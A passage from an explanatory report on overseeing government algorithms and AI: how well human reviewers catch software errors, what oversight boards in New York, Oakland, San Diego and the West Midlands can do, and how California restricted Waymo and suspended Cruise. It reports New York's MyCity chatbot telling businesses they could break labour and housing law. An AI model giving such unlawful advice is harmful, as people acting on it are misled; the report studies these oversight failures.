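EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. For a city, this suggests that fixing a biased system will do more good than asking staff to compensate for it. But discrimination is especially hard to catch one case at a time. A reviewer can see that a car is in a legal space, but cannot tell from a single loan refusal that the software refuses foreigners more often.

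In *Just like I thought*, a 2023 experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendation had no effect on their trust in it. Officers' reliance on their own judgement is encouraging when they are right and the software is wrong, but when both make the same mistake, officers will take the software's answer as confirmation.

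These experiments show that people can disagree with software and still fail to correct its mistakes, which does not support the view that officials simply obey machines. The participants judged invented cases, whereas a reviewer of parking fines may see hundreds of almost identical photographs in an hour. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how many errors such a reviewer would miss.

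### Whether requiring oversight makes things worse

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. The requirement gives officials a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty system because a person will check it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame that person.

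Green proposes putting the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight will work. The public would then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

The Dutch case supports part of this argument. Gemeente Rotterdam and Heerma both cite the human checks to show that the fines are not fully automated, which would be true even if the reviewers caught no mistakes. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that human control of one step cannot make up for shortcomings in the rest of the process.

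One reply to Green is that governments should test oversight instead of giving up on it. A commentary in The Parliament Magazine called for the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, to make such tests mandatory. It cited the death in 2018 of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent. Green would also require evidence that oversight works, so the two positions differ mainly on whether the public must approve the system as well.

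The final AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is enough, since the bias also depends on the system's design and the conditions in which people work. A warning on the screen will not help a reviewer who has three seconds for each photograph. Ford School (2025) quotes a similar remark by Green that overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

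A second reply is that review sometimes works well, and removing it would leave people worse off. An officer standing next to a car can see a disability card that the photograph doesn't show. Inspectors find faulty wiring after software has approved a solar permit. In both examples, the person has information that the software lacked. Review is weakest when the person has only the information the software had, and Green's criticism applies most strongly to those cases.

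Green's argument is not a reason for a city to drop its reviewers. Spatola (2026) observed in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard for AI in government in the United States. A council that is assured of human review should ask what share of the software's errors the reviewers catch. If the department does not know, the council should decide whether it would approve the system with nobody checking it.

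### How many cases staff can take

Escalation uses up the time that automation saves, so a city has to work out how many escalated cases its staff can handle. Saseendran reported that Dubai expected its 93 agents to save 812,000 hours a year across 34 million tasks, or about 1.4 minutes a task.

Suppose that each escalated task takes a member of staff 10 minutes. This figure is an assumption, and Dubai has not published one.

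| Share of tasks escalated | Tasks for staff each year | Staff hours | Saving that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 340,000 | 57,000 | 755,000 hours |
| 5% | 1.7 million | 283,000 | 529,000 hours |
| 10% | 3.4 million | 567,000 | 245,000 hours |
| 14.3% | 4.9 million | 812,000 | None |

The time saving disappears when the share of tasks the agents escalate equals the minutes saved per task divided by the minutes an escalated task takes. Here, 1.43 minutes divided by 10 minutes gives 14.3%. If each escalated task took 20 minutes, the limit would be about 7%. This assumes that Dubai's forecast does not already allow for escalation. If it does, the agents can escalate more tasks before the saving runs out.

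Even at 30 seconds each, having a person approve every task would take 283,000 hours of staff time, as much as escalating one task in twenty. Thirty seconds would also be too short to review many of the tasks properly.

A city should compare escalation rules by how many errors they find for the staff time they take. Suppose that software handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A narrow rule sends 500 cases to staff, including 100 of the wrong ones. A broader rule sends 2,000, including 160 of the wrong ones. At 10 minutes a case, the broader rule takes another 250 hours and shows reviewers another 60 errors. That is about four hours for each extra error they see, or more than eight for each one they notice if they miss half.

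It may be reasonable to spend eight hours preventing a wrongful cut to someone's rent payment, but not correcting a misfiled leave request. The calculation also shows why a city needs to know how good its reviewers are to set sensible triggers. A broader trigger may even worsen their reviews if the extra cases force them to work faster.

### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test of human review is to put known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. A city can take these errors from past cases in which a resident won an objection. It must prevent the test cases from taking effect, so that a missed error does not become a real fine.

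Suppose that a parking department seeds 100 errors and its reviewers catch 70. With a sample of that size, the true catch rate probably lies between about 60% and 78%. Results for each type of error may be more useful than the average. Suppose 50 of the errors were misread plates, and the other 50 involved a disability card half hidden by a reflection. If reviewers caught 48 of the first group but only 22 of the second, the department would know which kind of mistake to work on. Even if reviewers catch all 50 errors in a test, they could still be missing up to about 6% of such errors in general.

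Seeded errors should be rare, because people spot mistakes better when they expect many of them. If every fifth case in a test is wrong, the results will overstate how well reviewers catch errors in their normal work. Staff should know that the department runs these tests, but not which cases are included. Managers should use the results to improve the work before they use them to judge anyone. Otherwise, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting everything that looks slightly odd.

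The override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer rejects the software's proposal, is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A rate of 2% could mean that the software makes few errors or that reviewers approve its proposals without checking them. The city needs a separate estimate of the error rate to tell the difference. If site visits show that 100 of 1,000 proposed fines are wrong, and reviewers rejected only 20 of the 1,000, the reviewers caught at most a fifth of the errors. The city should also compare override rates between neighbourhoods and groups of residents, since the Dutch experiments suggest that people may question the software more readily for some groups than for others.

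Time per case can show that a proper check was impossible. If a reviewer needs to look at four photographs and approves a fine in two seconds, the approval means little. A longer time proves less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Combining time with seeded errors is more informative. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors when they take 20 seconds per case and 45% when they take 5. Reviewing 40,000 cases a day would take 222 hours of work at the slower pace and 56 at the faster one. The city can then decide openly whether catching more errors justifies paying for the additional staff.

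The software's influence on reviewers is harder to see, because a reviewer who agrees with it may have reached the same answer independently. To detect that influence, another official can decide the same case blind, without seeing the software's proposal or the first reviewer's answer. Suppose reviewers who see the proposal agree with it in 392 of 400 cases, but officials who don't see it reach the proposed result in only 352. The difference of 40 cases suggests that the proposal is swaying the reviewers. It doesn't show who is right, so someone with better evidence has to examine the cases on which the reviewers and the blind officials disagree.

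For parking fines, better evidence comes from sending an officer to the car. A second reviewer with the same photograph would miss the same hidden card, and one in New York would have approved the same tickets from the warning period. Municipalities that already send an officer every time could test photograph-only review by recording what the officer would have decided from the photograph alone and comparing it with what the officer found on the street.

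A city that has already automated part of a service can also compare decisions made before and after automation. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes such a project in five Swedish municipalities, where software proposes decisions that social workers may review. The researchers are comparing approval rates and the size of payments, including differences by gender and ethnicity, against a standard norm for social assistance. They are also examining why social workers reconsider a proposal.

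ECGI criticizes AI rules for tending to examine the algorithm's predictions in isolation even when a person makes the final decision. A city should measure the errors that remain after review, because those errors reach residents. If reviewers miss errors visible on the screen, they may need more time or fewer cases. If the screen does not show what they need, the city has to give them another source of information or send someone to look.

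## Getting approval from an oversight body

An oversight body is a board, council committee or office outside the project team that advises on, approves, audits or stops a system. Being outside the team matters because a department has an obvious reason to withhold bad results, such as a parking department's finding that its reviewers miss half the software's errors. New York City has tried several kinds of oversight body since 2018, but most had no power to compel agencies to act. In California, the elected councils of Oakland and San Diego vote on surveillance technology. In England, an ethics committee advises West Midlands Police.

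### What each power is worth

Suppose a benefits department wants to test software that sorts claims. An advisory board can warn that the software makes too many errors, but only if the department shares the error rates. A board that can demand documents can obtain those rates itself. If the department also needs the board's approval, it has to address the warning before the test starts. Auditors usually review the software later, after it has sorted thousands of claims. Complaints can reveal cases that nobody thought to test, and a body with the power to suspend the software can act on them.

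| Power | Who has it | Who chooses them | If a department disregards them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | West Midlands Police's ethics committee | The police commissioner and the force | The project can go ahead, but the advice is public |
| Demand documents | New York City's comptroller | Voters | The auditors publish what the department failed to produce |
| Approve before launch | Oakland's city council | Voters | The department is breaking the law, and residents can sue |
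| Audit | New York State's comptroller | Voters | The auditors return and report again |
| Hear complaints | New York City's new algorithm office | The city administration | The office can take corrective action |
| Suspend | New York City's mayor | Voters | The department has to comply |

An adviser without formal power can still have influence, but only if its advice is public, because Bovens's definition of accountability counts bad publicity as a consequence. Even then, a city can proceed against the advice, as Amsterdam did when its participation council, which represents people on benefits, objected to software for screening claims.

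### A task force that could not demand information

New York launched a task force on automated decision systems in 2018, under Mayor Bill de Blasio. It took almost a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to publish a report, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*.

The law behind the task force gave outside experts no way to demand information about the city's systems, according to a 2019 news article reposted on techyes.pages.dev. One of those experts, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, worried that city officials were in effect overseeing their own accountability. Rashida Richardson, then at the AI Now Institute, a research group, doubted that the public would have a real say. She and other advocates wrote to the task force suggesting ways to involve the public, and later wrote again asking it to hurry.

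De Blasio adopted one of the task force's recommendations by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer. In 2022, the next mayor, Eric Adams, cut the post and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation. A city council law that requires agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year has lasted longer. The list grew from 31 tools in 2022 to 86 in 2025, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026).

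Meanwhile, the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, was auditing how city agencies governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The sample included the police, the schools, the buildings department and the child welfare agency. The auditors found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). Agencies had to report certain uses of AI each year, but they had no rules or guidance on how to use it.

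### The Action Plan and the chatbot

In 2023, New York City Mayor Eric Adams's administration published the *NYC AI Action Plan*, which set 37 goals. In an opening letter, Adams called it a "vital roadmap for productive and responsible use" and said one purpose of the city's AI was to help business owners. The plan's guidance was voluntary. The Office of Technology and Innovation later said it had "addressed" 35 of the goals, but the news site Route Fifty could not determine which goals the office had started and which it had finished.

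That autumn the city also released an AI chatbot for business owners, as part of an online portal called MyCity. Two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024. They received answers that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which a city law forbids. Another answer suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and the chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage.

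No official had to approve the chatbot's answers before shopkeepers saw them. The chatbot made no decisions about anyone, but a business could break the law by following incorrect advice from the city.

A body with the power to approve the chatbot could have tested it with little effort by asking 50 questions to which officials already knew the answers. A chatbot that got one answer in ten wrong would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of answering all 50 correctly. One that got one in fifty wrong would have a 36% chance, so the test would catch a bad system more reliably than a mediocre one. The tester would also need to choose the questions independently of the project team, which is likely to pick questions whose answers it has already fixed.

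The city kept the chatbot running after its errors became public. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that Adams acknowledged the problems and said the chatbot needed real-world experience to improve. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. But in March 2025, about a year after the first report, the city widened the chatbot's scope from business to general city services.

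The Office of Technology and Innovation had built the chatbot and was also responsible for the city's guidance on AI. It could hardly review its own product independently, and no other body was responsible for doing so.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined the whole MyCity project. By October 2025 the technology office had spent more than $100 million on the project through more than 120 agreements. It had paid one contractor $2.5 million for work that was to include detailed plans and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these repeatedly over many months, but the office produced no evidence that the contractor had delivered them. The auditors also found that the project's chatbot, still officially in testing, did not answer accurately or consistently.

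The technology office disagreed with all seven of the comptroller's recommendations. It argued, among other things, that it had developed MyCity step by step and had never expected a final plan from the contractor. The auditors replied that the contracts called for plans with milestones. They could only record the disagreement in their report, and by then the city had spent the money.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office two days after the audit came out. In January 2026 he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money, estimating its cost at around half a million dollars. It was no longer available by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had decided to leave it running about 22 months earlier.

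The mayor's spokesperson said that a member of the transition team had seen the news reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The audit may have helped, but the city did not say so. Journalists did the testing that an oversight body would have done, and their findings led to a shutdown only once the city had a new mayor who was looking for savings and had no stake in the project.

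### The GUARD Act

The New York City Council passed three bills on 25 November 2025, together called the GUARD (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure) Act. The main one, Intro 199, creates an office of algorithmic accountability. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced the bill in February 2024, and the council approved it 21 months later by 48 votes to none.

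The office has to assess the risks of an algorithmic tool before an agency starts using it, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action. It reports to the mayor and the council. Intro 926 requires citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. Under Intro 1024, the office publishes a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use. Residents could compare it with the agencies' annual list and ask about any tool that appears only on the agencies' list.

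Such an assessment might have changed the child welfare agency's tool, which scores how likely a child is to suffer severe harm, using factors such as the neighbourhood, the mother's age and the number of siblings. *The Race to Regulate* (Kring-Schreifels, 2026) reports that the tool's developers drew on 279 variables from cases in 2013 and 2014. Outsiders still do not know how many cases the developers used or how they tested the result. An assessor could have required both answers before any family received a score.

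The New York City Council says the act replaces guidance with enforceable standards. The Council calls the office independent, but the mayor's administration has to create and staff it. A law now requires the office to exist, so a mayor cannot abolish it as easily as Adams cut the algorithms officer's position, but can still leave it understaffed.

The act also left much undecided. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, pointed out to the council that the bills did not specify the standards or set criteria for audits. It is also unclear how much the assessments will bind agencies, because the summary of Intro 199 includes a requirement for an assessment but not for a tool to pass it. An agency could conceivably launch a tool despite a poor assessment, and the office would then have to rely on corrective action. The office should decide in advance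 whether that includes switching a system off.

### Six posts for 86 tools

The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. Gutiérrez's staff had drafted a memo for the incoming administration to keep the work from stalling. In August, City Hall said the office was moving ahead and had six posts in the budget. As of September, the city had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Budgeting for the posts does not mean they were filled, and there was no public sign that the office had assessed any system.

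City Hall hired Richardson, who had criticised the task force in 2019, as a senior technology adviser. City & State (2026) described the job as a link between a deputy mayor, the technology office and the Mayor's Office of Operations, so it is separate from the new algorithm office.

An office of six people could do useful work if it chose its cases carefully. If two people handle complaints and management, and the other four each take four weeks to assess a tool, the office could assess 46 tools in a year of 46 working weeks. Agencies have added an average of about 18 tools a year to the annual list since 2022. If that continues, the office would have time for 28 existing tools a year and would need about three years to assess all 86. It would do better to assess the tools that affect children, housing or policing first and give the rest a short form.

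On 27 August 2026 DiNapoli's auditors published a follow-up to their 2023 report. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had "partially implemented" all three of the earlier report's recommendations, which were to adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in its policies and fill them. The city had written definitions, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun developing a way to assess risk. But it still had no requirements for approving AI tools, no procedures for ensuring that data were good enough and no monitoring for accuracy and bias. Agencies still disagreed about what counted as AI.

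The auditors were particularly concerned that so much depended on goodwill. Agencies reported their own tools, risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis", and the public had no formal way to raise concerns. The technology office responded that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more honestly, using more AI, or both. Government Technology reported that the council considers compliance with the reporting law to have been inconsistent.

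The findings describe the city as of April, two months before the new office was due, so they do not evaluate the GUARD Act. They do show how slowly an audit works, since three years after the first report the auditors could only publish another one.

Another council member, Julie Won, has proposed a second AI office, in the city's consumer protection department. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) would have the office hear complaints that someone has used AI in violation of consumer law. The consumer protection commissioner would appoint the office's director. The bill went to committee in May 2026. If it passes, residents may need help working out which office handles their complaint.

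### Where elected councils decide

Some American cities have surveillance-technology ordinances that require departments to get the elected council's approval before buying or using tools for monitoring people. These laws cover licence plate readers and similar equipment, whether or not it uses AI. They would not normally cover a chatbot or software that rejects housing claims.

Oakland's system grew out of protests against the Domain Awareness Center, a planned hub for combining camera feeds and other data from across the city. The council scaled back the project in 2014 and later created a Privacy Advisory Commission. The mayor and the eight council members each choose one of its nine volunteer members, so no single politician controls it.

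Under a 2018 ordinance, an Oakland department that wants a new tool writes an impact report and a use policy. The commission reviews both and recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the proposal. The council may approve it only after finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council without one.

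The council later removed some decisions from this process by banning the city's use of facial recognition in 2019 and of predictive policing in early 2021. In late 2025, it approved a contract for licence plate cameras from Flock Safety, although the commission had recommended against it.

The dispute over San Diego's streetlights began after the city had installed thousands of them with cameras and sensors. The city had presented them as a way to save energy and study traffic, but police started using the footage in investigations, and many residents learned of this only in 2019. The mayor cut off access to the cameras in 2020, and in 2022 the council passed an ordinance and created a Privacy Advisory Board. The mayor appoints its nine members and the council confirms them.

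In 2023 San Diego's police proposed a new network of 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers. The oversight board recommended rejecting it, but the council approved it that August. The ordinance had given departments one year to get approval for equipment they already used. The council extended that deadline by three years, and in early 2024 it exempted some kinds of technology from review.

A practical reason for the extra time was that San Diego's departments had hundreds of such tools. A volunteer board that reviews three tools at each monthly meeting would need more than eight years to review 300. But an exemption also removes tools from public view, so a council should explain why each kind of tool it exempts is harmless enough.

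### Advice to the police in the West Midlands

The West Midlands police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the region's police force, set up an ethics committee with the force in 2019, without a council vote. The committee's members come from outside the police and review the data projects that the force's analysts propose. They can support a project, ask for changes or more information, or advise against it. The chief constable then decides. The committee publishes its papers and minutes, so the public can find out if the chief constable rejects its advice.

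One of the committee's best-known cases was a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or a knife. In 2020 the developers found a coding error in how they had defined the training data. After they corrected it, the model was far less accurate than they had believed. The committee refused to support further work on the model in that form, and the police never put it into use.

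| Case | Advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| West Midlands' violence model, 2020 | Against continuing | The police did not use it |
| San Diego's streetlight cameras, 2023 | Against | The council approved them |
| Oakland's Flock cameras, 2025 | Against | The council approved them |

The committee with the least power behind it was the one that got its way, most likely because the violence model did not work and the police lost little by dropping it. Police in both Californian cities, by contrast, wanted cameras that did work. The committee did not find the coding error, but it probably helped by making the developers explain the new results to outsiders who had no reason to hope that the project would survive.

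These are prominent disputes, so they can't show how often boards prevail. Even a full count of approvals and refusals could mislead. A board might approve every proposal because it doesn't scrutinize them, or because departments have learned to drop bad ideas before the meeting. To tell the difference, a city would have to keep the first draft of each proposal and compare it with the version the board approved.

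### Whether boards stall useful pilots

John Paul Farmer, who was New York's chief technology officer under de Blasio, asked whether the GUARD Act's reviews would be quick enough for agencies' needs and whether the process would leave room to test low-risk tools. His worry is reasonable, because an overloaded ethics board could cause delays like the one a British council officer blamed on security checks.

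The cost of waiting for a review depends on the pilot. Suppose a pilot would save $20,000 a month and a review delays it by three months, at a cost of $60,000. Suppose also that one such pilot in ten would fail badly and the review would prevent half of those failures. The review would then prevent one failure for every twenty pilots reviewed, so it would pay for itself only if a failure cost more than $1.2 million. A ten-day review that prevented as many failures would pay for itself if a failure cost more than about $133,000.

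Building the foundations of New York's chatbot reportedly cost nearly $600,000. On these assumptions, a failure that cost that much would justify the ten-day review but not the three-month one, not counting any harm to businesses that followed the chatbot's answers.

A city can limit the delay by sorting proposals by risk and giving the board a 90-day deadline, as Oakland does. But a department that supplies its documents late can use up much of the board's review time. It would be fairer to start the 90 days when the board has everything it asked for.

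An agency without an oversight board may still be slow to deploy tools. In its statement on the GUARD Act, the New York council said that agencies without central review had often been unable to deploy tools at all. The council was arguing for its own bill, but the claim is plausible, since a cautious manager with no rules to follow may decide that doing nothing is safest.

Other employees go ahead without approval. *AI governance moves from policy to implementation in North American cities* (Leffring, 2026) summarises a white paper on five public bodies, including Los Angeles and San Francisco. The white paper found that policy alone does not stop "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's approval, and that agencies need to offer secure alternatives. If a board takes a year over every request, some staff will probably turn to tools that nobody has examined.

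None of the three disputes in the table supports the claim that boards block useful technology. Both Californian councils approved the cameras, and the West Midlands model was not useful. The San Diego police went without streetlight footage for about three years, but that was because a mayor was reacting to earlier secrecy, and the board did not exist for most of that time.

### Whether early review helps a pilot survive

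San Diego is the best evidence that public review can help a department that wants to use a new system. The city installed its first cameras without public rules for police use, and it lost access to them. The police got a second network after the proposal went through a board and a council vote. A department that wants a system to last could reasonably decide to have the public argument early.

The New York chatbot partly fits the same pattern. It launched without independent approval and ended as an embarrassment. An early test might have saved it if the city had then restricted it to questions it could answer. The test might equally have led the city to cancel it before launch, which would have been better for the city's budget and for anyone who relied on its answers. The chatbot lasted almost two years after its errors became public, so survival is a poor measure of success.

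Vendors may be willing to accept early scrutiny. Khaled Tawfik, San José's chief information officer, told Kring-Schreifels that vendors "are really welcoming that engagement" now that they have to fill in a fact sheet about their AI. A few years earlier, some had refused to give the city such information. But Tawfik runs the programme, and vendors that want a contract have good reason to express support.

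These cases make it hard to tell what effect any board had. Oakland and San Diego created their boards after a scandal, when residents were already suspicious and officials were already careful. Boards also tend to see the riskiest proposals. If those fail more often than others, review will look harmful even when it helps. In San Diego, a new mayor and a new police proposal arrived between the first cameras and the second, so the board's effect cannot be separated from theirs.

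A city that sends every AI project above $100,000 to a board could get better evidence on the effects of review by comparing projects that cost slightly more than the limit with those that cost slightly less. The two groups should be similar apart from the review, as long as departments don't split or trim projects to stay under the limit. The city would need to record the date of each application, what the board changed, when the system started and whether it was still running two years later. With only a few such projects a year in each city, several cities would have to pool their records to learn much.

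## Setting operating limits and keeping the power to stop

Whoever approves a system must also set its operating limits, meaning the places, times, case types and conditions in which it may act. Someone must also be able to stop it. Driverless taxis are the most detailed example, because their mistakes can injure people within seconds and California has regulated them since 2014. The state gives companies permission in stages. In November 2026 it withdrew part of the permission it had given Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

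### How California widens permission

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits and rewrote its rules in April 2026. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing stages, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the later stages. The table shows what the two articles require for ordinary cars.

| Stage | Main evidence | What the company may do |
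|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trials under controlled conditions, trained test drivers, $5 million of insurance or its equivalent, and a safety case | Let the car drive itself while a person in the driver's seat stands ready to take over |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles of self-driving with a person at the wheel, records of failures, crashes and hard braking, and a plan for police and firefighters | Run empty cars or carry passengers free of charge |
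| Public service | 50,000 miles without a driver, records of crashes and stuck cars, and a safety case for the service | Serve the public in the approved area, at the approved hours and on the approved types of road |
| Wider service | 25,000 test miles in the new conditions and an updated safety case | Add the new area, hours or type of road |

A safety case is a company's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover broken parts, cyberattacks, and cars that misjudge a situation even though nothing is broken, for example by driving past a closure sign. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review it.

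The company must certify that its cars are designed so they cannot drive themselves outside the approved conditions. This is stronger than a written instruction, just as blocking an AI agent's access to a database is better than telling it not to look.

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. The DMV's new rules left the commission's requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In November 2025 the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo may drive, but the company's plan to carry passengers in San Diego still depended on the commission, according to CBS News.

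Few companies have reached the stage of testing autonomous vehicles without a driver in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reported that 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver and six had received a permit to test without one.

The required mileage is weak evidence of safety by itself. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, software that crashed five times as often would average one injury crash in 50,000 miles and have a 37% chance of completing the test without any. A company could also drive 25,000 miles on freeways and encounter few overnight closures. The safety case, and limits that the DMV can tighten again, have to cover rare situations like these.

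### Waymo leaves the freeways twice

Waymo began offering driverless rides on California's freeways in November 2025, as Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. The state's older rules, which set no mileage for each stage, still applied then.

The first known incidents took place in Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway sections six times in April 2026. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* quotes the company's explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". Waymo's own safety committee halted freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on the problem.

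In May the same thing happened seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to detect closure signs or given priority to avoiding other hazards (The American Bazaar, 2026). Waymo then paused its freeway rides and said it expected to resume them soon (SFist, 2026). The company described the restriction as voluntary. In June it recalled 3,871 cars over the fault, and by 29 July they were starting to return to freeways (Holt, 2026).

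On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass two Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic so that a crew could clear debris. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

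The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, as saying that repeated incursions into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Dnistran says the encounter with the Highway Patrol was unrelated to the ban, but Groveman told KQED that it had contributed.

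"Imminent hazard" is a legal term here, meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely unless the DMV acts before it finishes investigating. The finding let the DMV restrict the permit at once instead of giving 30 days' notice. A company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

On the same day, Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all five markets that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order did not apply. Its freeway driving in effect went back to the first stage. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is consistent with the order, which covers the permits for public service and for driverless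 testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problems. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. On 18 November the restriction was still in force and the DMV had given no date for a decision. Carscoops (November 2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet. If a recall concerns the driving software, the DMV may suspend the affected cars for as long as the recall remains open.

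### Closing the freeways but not the streets

Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). Before April 2026 the DMV could not have ordered such a narrow restriction because, according to the California State Assembly paper, the 2018 rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also reduce the number of cars, limit their area, hours or types of road, keep them off the road in certain weather, or require a person on board.

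A narrower power is easier to use. The DMV acted six days after the three cars entered the closure, though nobody had been hurt. An official whose only option was to end half a million rides a week would probably have waited for stronger evidence or an injury.

A partial restriction protects people only if it covers every place where the fault can do harm. Waymo misjudged this in April, when it stopped freeway driving in Phoenix but not in California, although it used the faulty software in both places.

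The DMV's restriction could have the same weakness, because city streets have roadworks and police cars too. The main argument for treating city streets differently is speed, since a car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25. Lower speed makes a mistake less deadly but doesn't make it less likely, so San Francisco would have good reason to ask how often Waymo's cars enter closed streets at low speed.

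### What the crash figures leave out

Potter cites Waymo's claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. According to Fortune, the 82% figure comes from Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

That much driving supports leaving the city-street service open, but it is much less useful for judging the freeway service. Waymo chose the comparison, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads it used. The figure also averages all of Waymo's driving. Waymo had offered freeway rides in California for only about six months before the first pause, and the data end before the rides resumed.

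A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. Waymo said its recent encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, but so few cases are weak evidence of safety. If 16 cars had entered closures without hurting anyone, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as about 17%. One crash into a road crew could also injure several people but would count only once.

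The people at risk also differ. A passenger chooses to ride in a Waymo, while a construction worker behind the cones relies on every driver to obey the sign. A lower average crash rate does little to protect that worker if the few remaining crashes happen where people are standing in the road.

### Why Cruise lost its whole service

In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to run paid service around the clock. Days later, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the service down, so it worked with Cruise on a voluntary 50% cut to the company's fleet.

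On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing. According to the California State Assembly paper, it did so after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the whole video but had connection problems, and that they never mentioned the dragging. On either account, officials discussed the crash with Cruise without learning the most important fact about it.

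A regulator will find a partial restriction hard to justify when a company withholds information. The DMV would have needed to know what Cruise's car had done wrong to confine the company to certain streets or speeds, and it relied on Cruise for much of that information. The DMV knew enough about the fault in Waymo's cars to bar them from one type of road.

The comparison is imperfect, though. A pedestrian had been badly hurt, and the DMV could not yet impose a partial restriction by order, so it might have suspended Cruise even if the company had been fully open. Under the current rules, misrepresenting safety information is in itself a ground for immediate suspension.

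Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person at the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024, though GM still uses Cruise's technology in its driver-assistance system.

### What San Francisco can and cannot stop

In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to offer paid rides throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically, and stops that lasted from minutes to hours. Many of these were downtown or on bus routes, and many were on the 12% of streets that account for more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal injury crashes. The commission approved the expansion that August.

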